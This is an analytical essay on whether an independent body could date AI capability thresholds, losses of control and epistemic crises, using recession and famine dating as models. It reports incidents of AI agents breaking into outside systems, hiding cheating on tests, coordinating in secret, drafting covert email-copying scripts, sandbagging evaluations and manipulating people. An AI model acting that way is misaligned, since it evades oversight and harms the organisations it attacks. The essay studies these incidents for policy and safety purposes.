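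The companies avoided a fight over the date of AGI by removing most of what depended on it, much as Scotland stopped arguing about cold weeks by paying people every winter. They could do this because the money was the only reason they needed a date. A government that wants to know when to use emergency powers can't remove its need for a date in this way.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy, sets the precautions the company must take as its models become more dangerous. Its highest level is Critical. For hacking, OpenAI defines this as a suitably equipped model being able, without human direction, to find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems.

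That threshold is much more specific than the definition of AGI, because testers can give a model a well-protected system and see whether it breaks in. Applying it still takes judgment, since OpenAI's summary does not give a number for "many", and a model that fails a test might succeed with better tools. The committee that dates American recessions has similar freedom to decide what counts as a "significant" decline.

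OpenAI announced its finding about GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, in two steps. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

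As an immediate result of the first announcement, OpenAI expanded its testing, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also linked the company's work on new safeguards to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

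"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a first step because it makes uncertainty a reason for caution. The IPC, by contrast, leaves a besieged town unclassified when it lacks the data. A wrong answer on 7 August would have slowed OpenAI's work for a few weeks, but ignoring a correct one could have exposed many other organisations to attack. The second step gave the company 25 days to collect better evidence without leaving the model under the old rules.

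The announcement came within a day of the conclusion, but the declaration lag is unknown. Astra presumably gained its hacking skills gradually during training, and the tests show only that it had them by early August. An outsider can't date the onset without knowing how often OpenAI tested earlier versions and what it found. A developer that tested less often would find dangerous abilities later, but might appear to have acted just as promptly.

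OpenAI released Astra on 3 September even though the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the release's protections as significantly strengthened. Because of the designation, OpenAI introduced measures including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework calls for stronger safeguards at this level, both during development and before release, so the release did not in itself breach it. But OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the evaluations and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

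OpenAI's decision to place the model at the Critical level slowed an important product during intense competition. That is some evidence that a developer will report bad news about its own model, although a critic could say that OpenAI had every reason to find the product safe to sell, and a reason to choose the Critical label, which advertises how capable the model is. The decision is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if reporting bad news meant cancelling the product.

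OpenAI publicly records some later changes. In the log for Astra's system card, which describes its safety tests, OpenAI (2026) noted on 22 September that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It added the new versions' results in an appendix. The NBER committee also leaves its old announcements in place when the data change, so readers can see what it knew at the time.

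### Anthropic rewrites the consequence

A developer can weaken a threshold by changing what it has promised to do when the threshold is crossed, even if the number and the test stay the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

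A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models may soon come from companies that take fewer precautions, and the pause will have made nobody safer. But this argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The difference by 2026 was that a pause would cost much more.

The new condition is also harder for outsiders to check. They could already dispute whether the safeguards were adequate, but now they would also have to know how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends on unreleased models at several secretive companies. Anthropic can still choose to pause when it has no lead, but people can no longer tell from the policy that it will.

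Congress did something similar when it shortened the wait for drought payments without changing the drought categories. But Congress had to pass a law, while Anthropic could change its policy by itself. If a threshold is meant to restrain a company, someone else probably needs to control what happens when the company crosses it.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. The index put the share of that work led by Claude at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The "leading" category covers work that Claude does under human supervision. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overestimate Claude's role, the 26% is too high, and if Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, part of the rise may come from that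 change.

Anthropic also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one. The two results may seem to conflict, but simple arithmetic shows why they need not. Let s be the share of the work that Claude takes over, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and let k be how many times faster Claude does it. If the tasks have to follow one another and the rest of the work takes as long as before, then

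overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If Claude did 26% of the work (s = 0.26) three times as fast as a person, research would go about 1.21 times as fast. Even if Claude finished its share instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the other 74%. To double the pace at three times human speed, Claude would have to do 75% of the work.

The actual relationship is more complicated, because Claude also helps people with work that it doesn't lead. If that help made them 1.5 times as fast, and Claude's own share took no time, the pace would about double. But people also have to spend time checking Claude's work, which slows the pace. The index therefore can't show how much faster research is going, and a body that wanted to know would have to measure the pace directly.

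Measuring the pace again requires a baseline, because Anthropic could also have sped up by hiring more people or buying more computers. Attributing a change to AI means estimating how fast research would have gone without it. The word "sustained" delays a declaration, as "more than a few months" does for recessions. A threshold of 25% on the index would have produced a declaration in August 2026, but a threshold of a doubled pace did not, and Anthropic did not announce that it had crossed a risk threshold for automated research.

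### One model with three time horizons

An outside body would have less at stake than a developer, but it could still have trouble measuring what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes one of the best-known continuous indicators of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as task length increases. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

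In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks. A model can cheat by, for example, exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under another way of scoring the cheating.

A made-up model shows how a modest amount of cheating can shift the result. Suppose that on tasks that take a person 16 hours, the model succeeds honestly 45% of the time, cheats 15% of the time and fails 40% of the time. Suppose also that each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by 0.6. The horizon is then

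16 hours × 2^d, where d = ln(odds of success at 16 hours) / ln(1/0.6)

| How the tester scores cheating | Odds of success at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 45 to 55 | 12 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 45 to 40 | 19 hours |
| As success | 60 to 40 | 28 hours |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. The horizon still more than doubles, because the success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer and a small change in it moves the 50% point a long way. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest figure was at least 24 times its lowest.

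An employer would count a cheating attempt as a failure, because the model has not done the task. But scoring it that way may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, but models may cheat more often on the tasks they find hardest.

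METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. In May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and two of the three figures were above that limit. The lowest figure is therefore safer to quote, though it may still be wrong.

If a declaration body had set its threshold at 40 hours, an ordinary working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below it on one reading (11.3 hours) and far above it on the other two (71 and 270 hours). If time horizons double every four months, the lowest reading is about ten and a half months of progress behind the middle one and a year and a half behind the highest. Economists arguing over the date of a modern American recession usually disagree by a month or a quarter.

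## Could a body date a loss of control over AI?

A declaration body would have to decide what counts as a loss of control over AI before it could date one. Published definitions differ so much that several losses of control occurred in 2026 under the broadest and none has ever occurred under the strictest.

### Four definitions

The broadest definition of loss of control is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also require the consequences to be unintended and potentially catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by experts led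 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, limits the term to cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works and found no agreed definition of loss of control. They proposed three degrees of it instead.

| Definition | What must happen | Regaining control |
|---|---|---|
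| EU code of practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | May be easy |
| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences | May be easy |
| International AI Safety Report | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | Extremely costly or impossible |
| Apollo: deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Relatively easy |
| Apollo: bounded | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible |
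| Apollo: strict | The most severe and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Impossible |

Stix and colleagues point out that the EU wording arguably covers a model that cheats on a test, since its user can't reliably direct it to do the task. The Safety Report's wording doesn't cover that, and it has changed between editions. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a loss of control counted if it could be reversed at extreme expense. The 2026 edition counts such cases. A body that adopted the current wording each year would have an inconsistent series of dates.

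Apollo's scale comes closest to a numerical threshold. A "deviation" becomes "bounded loss of control" at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took this figure from a 2011 US government assessment and adjusted it for inflation. The assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, but it used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so Stix and colleagues could reasonably have set their threshold much lower. They also warn that none of their boundaries is exact.

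They score each event from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Extinction scenarios are at the top of the scale, at $550 trillion. A cost of $1.4 billion scores 62, and doubling the cost adds about two points. They meant to score severity separately from persistence, which measures how hard the harm is to interrupt, but the scenarios they found rarely contained enough detail, so they used the same dollar figure for both. An AI system that had escaped permanently but hadn't yet cost anyone anything would therefore score near zero on persistence, although a body looking for an onset date would care most about the moment of escape.

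Only 12 of the scenarios in the literature were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated, and the lowest estimate was $30 billion. None of the 12 was a mere deviation. The research behind the scale is therefore little help with incidents of the size that happened in 2026.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) identifies a more basic problem that even a precise damage threshold wouldn't solve. People who define loss of control rarely explain what control is, so it's hard to say how much of it anyone had to begin with.

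### What developers must already report

Two laws already require AI developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the most advanced models, and the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

| Law | What triggers a report | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or removes them without permission, resulting in death or injury | Yes |
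| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes |
| SB 53 | Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Yes |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
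| EU AI Act | A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | A breach must have occurred |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |

In California, developers don't have to report a loss of control under that heading if it injures nobody. They would have to report it only if it involved a kind of deception that the law covers. The EU code requires developers to assess the risk of loss of control in advance, but that assessment doesn't establish when a loss of control happened.

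*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares deadlines for reporting AI incidents. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. These periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that takes three months to notice one can still report it on time.

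### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 had a definite beginning, which should make them easier to date than a recession. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The dates and consequences come mainly from Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*.

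| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three outside organisations | From April | July | 30 July | One business had user data copied and records deleted; real systems installed a malicious package |
| OpenAI's agents enter a Medicare statistics portal in Australia | June | By 10 September | To the government on 10 September, to the public later that month | Agents opened public and non-public files |
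| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, no later than 16 July; by OpenAI, 19 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July | Agents obtained several credentials and a limited set of internal data |
| An OpenAI research model contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September | Training ran on for two and a half hours after an automatic stop failed |

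OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian agency. If that period began with the access, the access happened on about 18 June. According to the Russian magazine Profile, Anthropic searched for such cases only after OpenAI's July disclosure, so its three incidents might otherwise have stayed unknown for longer. Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

These lags are much shorter than the NBER committee's, but they depended on somebody happening to look. Hugging Face announced its break-in three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. Most organisations are probably worse at spotting intruders than large technology companies.

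All four definitions predate these incidents, so the following verdicts are inferences from the wording and not rulings by the people who wrote it.

The 20 September incident fits the EU code best. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, so for two and a half hours the company could not reliably shut the model down. A body could date that loss of control almost to the minute, but the harm seems to have been slight. In another incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, one of its agents wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The EU wording arguably covers this too, because nobody was directing the agent to do it, even though it never ran the scripts.

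Hugging Face is a harder case because OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so it never tried to stop it. The EU wording doesn't clearly separate failing to watch a system from being unable to stop it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doesn't doubt that this was a loss of control. He told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

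Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the label. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she argued that people were mistaking a badly designed reward, on a task the models had been told to do, for autonomy. She may be right about the cause, but a system can be out of control without having a motive, as a car with a jammed accelerator is, and the EU and RAND definitions don't require one.

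Whether the break-ins meet RAND's definition depends on how a body reads the word "potentially". The known damage at Hugging Face was limited, but a similar attack on a hospital network or a bank might have done much more. None of the three sets of break-ins qualifies on what actually happened, but all three might if a body also counts what could have happened.

None of the incidents meets the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control within hours or days at a bearable cost. On Apollo's scale they are deviations, since nothing disclosed suggests losses near $1.4 billion. SB 53's fourth trigger may apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents reportedly concealed their cheating on a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. A UN panel's report on the attack, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*,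 found that they went to "extreme lengths" to do so.

Even for the Hugging Face attack, the date when control was lost is open to dispute. The break-in began on 11 July, but OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The loss of control could be dated to the attack or to the start of this coordination, which nobody had authorised or noticed.

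### Counting incidents

A body could track how often incidents happen instead of judging them one at a time. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, has done this since November 2025. It counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

The record is weak evidence of a real increase. Over 30 days, those rates come to about 339 and 315 incidents. If incidents are independent, the difference of 24 is slightly smaller than its standard deviation (√(339 + 315), or about 26), so chance could easily account for it. The Observatory works from users' posts on the social network X, according to Profile, and the July window included the news about Hugging Face, which may have prompted people to post about odd behaviour they would have ignored in June.

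The count also leaves out most of what developers know. The Observatory had recorded just over 1,600 incidents in 2026 by late summer. In September, Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of these had caused no harm outside the companies, and the two counts surely use different definitions. Even so, an outside body relying on public posts would have a small and unrepresentative sample.

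### Losing control without an incident

People could also lose control gradually, without any break-in or failed stop, but most of the definitions leave this out. The Safety Report sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer do without it, and Stix and colleagues exclude it as too uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes it as a kind of accidental loss of control, but Gruetzemacher deals with the response and leaves detection and verification to others.

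*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that societies serve ordinary people as well as they do because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives people influence even where they can't vote. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, companies and governments need people less, and competition pushes them to replace people whether or not they want to. Some oil states already show that a government can ignore its citizens when it doesn't depend on their taxes.

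The second step in the paper's argument is that the losses reinforce each other. Companies that have automated can use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI-written news and entertainment can make those laws seem normal. People who turn to politics to fix the economy might find that they have lost influence there too. Eventually, even if no AI system ever broke a rule, they might be unable to reverse the process.

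The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a related "accumulative hypothesis", which she contrasts with the more familiar idea of a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine. In her account, harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and loss of trust build up and interact, making society less able to absorb shocks. Then a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. The final shock would be easy to date, but the date would be misleading because, like the date of an earthquake, it would leave out the slow causes.

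Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the main case on the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from how quickly organisations put it to use. New technologies have usually taken decades to spread because companies must reorganise, workers must retrain and regulators must catch up. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect people to have time to notice problems and fix them, and expect much human work to become supervising AI. They take gradual harms seriously, and think inequality and concentrated power deserve more attention than a rogue superintelligence.

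The evidence on speed is mixed. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and Bengio's group found that Americans took up general-purpose AI faster than the internet or the personal computer. But in the American data the group cites, use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, and those figures are already old. All of these figures also measure how many people use AI, not whether they could do without it.

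Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that adoption at work is slower than the headlines suggest, but their argument is weaker on competition. People will use the time a slow process gives them to correct it only if they have a reason to. Supervision costs money, and Bengio's group notes that companies under pressure may cut back on safeguards.

### Depth, diffusion and duration

The NBER has never applied its criteria to AI, so this comparison is only an exercise.

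Diffusion, or how widely a crisis has spread, is the criterion that carries over best to AI. Surveys already measure AI use by sector and country, and a body could reasonably refuse to declare a general loss of control if only software companies were affected. It would still need to know how many organisations could carry on without AI, which few surveys measure.

Duration is useful too, because it would rule out brief failures. A hospital that can't override its scheduling system for a day has had an outage, but if it still can't after six months, it probably depends on the system.

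Depth is the hardest criterion to apply. The committee looks for a peak, but people have been handing over control to machines since long before modern AI. Autopilots, credit scores and trading programs all reduced someone's direct control, usually for good reasons. A body that looked for the peak of human control might have to place it in the nineteenth century. It would instead need to ask how much control people still had, as the IPC asks how much food people have.

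Before it declares a recession, the committee imagines an immediate turnaround, which doesn't help here either. A loss of control matters most if it can't be reversed, and by the time the harm is beyond doubt, it could be too late for anyone to do anything about it.

### A famine-style test

A scale of phases does not require finding a peak, and several groups have proposed one for abrupt cases. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), uses warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation and Level 5 is a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Chinese guidance for generative AI services sorts security incidents into four severity levels. These scales grade incidents and warning signs, whereas the famine test measures outcomes across a population.

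The famine test could be adapted to gradual loss of control as follows. The thresholds are invented for illustration, and neither the IPC nor IST has proposed them.

| Test | Invented threshold | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 20% of essential services can't run for a week without AI | Inspectors, through drills |
| Failed correction | 30% of attempts to correct or stop an AI system fail for at least a day | Developers and the organisations using the systems |
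| Harm | In the past year, 1% of adults suffered serious harm from an AI decision that nobody could reverse | Household surveys |

Requiring all three tests to be met would stop heavy use of AI from counting as a crisis by itself. The first and third tests also don't need developers' data. Famine analysts measure children for malnutrition instead of counting food deliveries. Similarly, inspectors could switch off a hospital's AI for a drill, with doctors standing by, and record whether the service fails. If 20 out of 100 services failed, the true failure rate would probably be between about 12% and 28%. Halving that margin would take 400 drills, which would be expensive but not unreasonable.

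The second test is much harder, because developers and their customers hold the records and have reasons to define a failed correction narrowly. The systems may also behave differently when someone is checking. Bengio's group reports that models now regularly recognize test prompts as tests, and that some have scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Governments may hide data from a body measuring famine, but measuring malnourished children doesn't change their size.

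A rule on the famine model would at least let the body make a finding when records were missing. Like the IPC, the body could have a category for findings with reasonable evidence, so a developer couldn't prevent a finding merely by withholding its logs. The body would then face the objection Israel made to the IPC about deaths in Gaza, that it had inferred the most important number.

### No past cases

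Economists can check a recession rule against past recessions, and famine analysts have past famines. Nobody has a past loss of control on the scale of the Safety Report's definition. Suppose that a rule had correctly identified all six of the recessions since 1980. If recessions are independent and alike, the highest miss rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

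With no past cases, the limit is 100%. The thresholds in the table could be far too high or far too low, and no data exist to show which.

The four smaller incidents in 2026 help a little, because a body can learn from them how long developers take to notice an intrusion and whether automatic stops work. But a large loss of control might not develop like a small one, and a gradual one might involve no intrusions.

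### When a late date is useless

A late recession date does little damage because policymakers act without it. If a loss of control over AI can become permanent, a date that arrives after that point has lost most of its value. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss has a 5% chance of becoming permanent in each month after it begins. The NBER committee takes an average of 7.3 months to announce a peak. After that long, the chance that people can still reverse the loss is 0.95^7.3, or about 69%. If the monthly chance of permanence is 20% instead, the chance that they can still reverse it is only about 20%.

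That would favour early findings based on weaker evidence, such as the IPC's "risk of famine". RAND's researchers found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so even an early finding might not prompt one. The warnings would also often be wrong, or look wrong because somebody acted on them. If companies restored human supervision after a warning and no crisis followed, critics would call the warning a false alarm, as they could with Somalia in 2022.

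A date might still be worth having if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI diffuses slowly, because a body could take a year over its findings and people would still have time to respond. If diffusion is fast, the findings would mostly come too late for a response.

### Who could do it

None of the four likeliest hosts has a mandate to date a loss of control.

| Candidate | Mandate | Access to data | Independence |
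|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yearly reports and short briefs on non-military AI | No power to demand it | Members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN doesn't approve their findings |
| EU scientific panel | Alerts the EU's AI Office to risks from general-purpose models | Can ask the European Commission to request information from developers | Members must be independent of AI companies, but the Commission decides what to do |
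| National AI security institutes | Test advanced models | Often good, sometimes before release, but usually by agreement with developers | Usually part of a government |
| US–China incident channel | Lets two governments tell each other about AI incidents | Whatever each side knows and chooses to share | None |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has come closest to dating a loss of control. On 21 September, 72 days after the Hugging Face attack began, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the attack. That is faster than the NBER committee's record of about four months. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and found that three conditions for it (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed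 it) had occurred together. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms, and it is supposed to avoid prescribing policy, which should protect it from the criticism that the Famine Review Committee invited in Gaza. But Bengio, one of its two chairs, has warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so critics would question his neutrality. The National reports that the members include only findings with broad scientific support, which makes their findings credible but poorly suited to early warning. The panel has acknowledged that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

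The EU panel has better legal tools. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the Commission can then demand documents or have experts evaluate the model. But these powers are aimed mainly at models on the European market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Alerts also go to officials, so the public might never be told a date.

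National institutes probably know the most. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 cases of models attempting social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information). Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But an institute that relies on developers' goodwill could lose its access after an unwelcome finding, and its own government could pressure it, as the American government pressured FEWS NET.

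The US–China channel, which Washington announced on 25 September 2026, would connect the two governments with the most power to act. According to the UN panel, their countries hold 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. A private warning between them could come faster than one from any committee. But each government would be judging its own companies, and would have little reason to tell the other, or the public, about an embarrassing failure.

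A process modeled on the IPC's could combine these strengths. National institutes could assemble the confidential evidence, as the IPC's working groups do, and a separate panel with no stake in the result could review it and publish a finding. The panel would also need a way to start a review when an institute or a developer didn't want one. Somani and colleagues recommend disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, which would help because a developer's staff may know about an incident long before anyone else. In the Medicare case, the Australian government didn't learn of a breach of its own portal for 84 days.

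## Could a body date an epistemic crisis caused by AI?

An epistemic crisis in which a society gradually lost its ability to agree on what is true would not begin on a particular day, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did. A body would have to date it from continuous indicators, and most of the available ones are new, cover a short period or are heavily influenced by party politics.

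### What would count as a crisis

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an erosion of shared knowledge that no single AI product causes. AI systems produce text faster than anyone can check it, people stop trying to find out what is true because it takes too much effort, and chatbots gradually replace human experts.

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, distinguishes two ways a society could fail. In the first, credulity, people believe convincing fakes. In the second, cynicism, they believe nothing, so a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Credulity would tend to raise the level of trust measured in a survey, and cynicism would lower it. Unlike falling employment, which is nearly always bad news, falling trust is bad only if the sources still deserve to be trusted.

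*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a further problem, "Epistemia", in which people accept an answer because it is fluent, without weighing the evidence. Someone who does this with a good chatbot may hold mostly true beliefs but probably won't notice when the chatbot gets something wrong.

These accounts suggest four things to measure: trust in shared sources, the accuracy of people's beliefs, the share of content that AI writes, and how much people rely on AI for judgement.

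### Trust in the news

Gallup has the longest record on trust. In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* The next reading, in 1997, was 53%, and by 2025 the figure was 28%. It had already dropped to 40% in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can't explain most of the decline.

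Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026) reported that the figure rose to 33% in 2026. The 2025 survey had a margin of error of four points, according to Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low*. If the 2026 margin was similar, the margin on the change is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the whole rise could be due to chance.

The rise in Republicans' trust in the media is probably real. It was 8% in Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025) and 22% a year later, while Democrats' trust went from 51% to 50%. Gallup's own account, *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026), attributes the overall rise mainly to Republicans. Supporters of both parties had access to the same AI systems, so politics is a likelier explanation than AI.

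Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) shows how badly a fixed threshold would work, though its readings go back only to 2016. Pew asks about information from national news organisations and counts people who have "some" trust, so its figures are much higher than Gallup's. They were 58% in June 2021, 61% in August 2022, 59% in September 2024, 67% in March 2025, 56% in September 2025 and 62% in September 2026. With a threshold of 60%, a body would have declared three crises and three recoveries in just over five years.

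Even one pollster can get conflicting results within a year. In June 2026 Gallup found record-low confidence in television news and newspapers, according to *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds* (Bannister, 2026), an article for the conservative site NewsBusters. Three months later Gallup reported the rise in media trust, which it had measured with a differently worded question.

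### What AI writes and what people believe

The share of web pages containing AI-written text is useful as an indicator largely because it was close to zero before 2022. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the public web taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI detectors on the pages and used the pre-2022 snapshots to estimate how often the detectors misclassified human writing as AI-written.

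By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The researchers used the same source and method throughout, so their figures can be compared over time but are harder to compare with other counts. The firm Graphite found that AI's share of newly published English articles roughly levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. Both results can be right, because a steady stream of new AI articles still raises AI's share of everything online.

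AI text is also spread unevenly across sites. It appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, 11.6% of pages on the most-linked ones and 5.8% of .gov pages. People who mostly read large, established sites therefore probably see it on fewer pages than the overall figure of 24%. That figure also counts a correct bus timetable tidied up by AI the same as an invented news story, so the rise is not in itself evidence of harm.

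The most direct sign of an epistemic crisis would probably be that people's beliefs had become less accurate, which trust surveys and counts of AI text don't measure. A body could quiz a random sample of adults every few months on questions with known answers, such as whether unemployment rose last year. But the questions would have to change with events, so scores might fall only because the new questions were harder. The body could leave out disputed topics to avoid arguments over the right answers, but a crisis would probably distort beliefs about those topics most.

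Chatbots are easier to test than people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a Russian propaganda network 33% of the time. The audit measures what users might be told, but some of them won't believe it.

### Relying on Claude for judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how people rely on AI for judgement, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, Claude's developer.

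The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, or in which the person handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. They rated each kind from none to severe. In a severe case of reality distortion, Claude might agree with a user that the government is plotting against them. The researchers call what they measured "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do.

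Reality distortion was the most common severe kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. In 0.048% of conversations, a user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, a user showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

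To find a trend, Sharma and colleagues needed older data than Anthropic normally keeps, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

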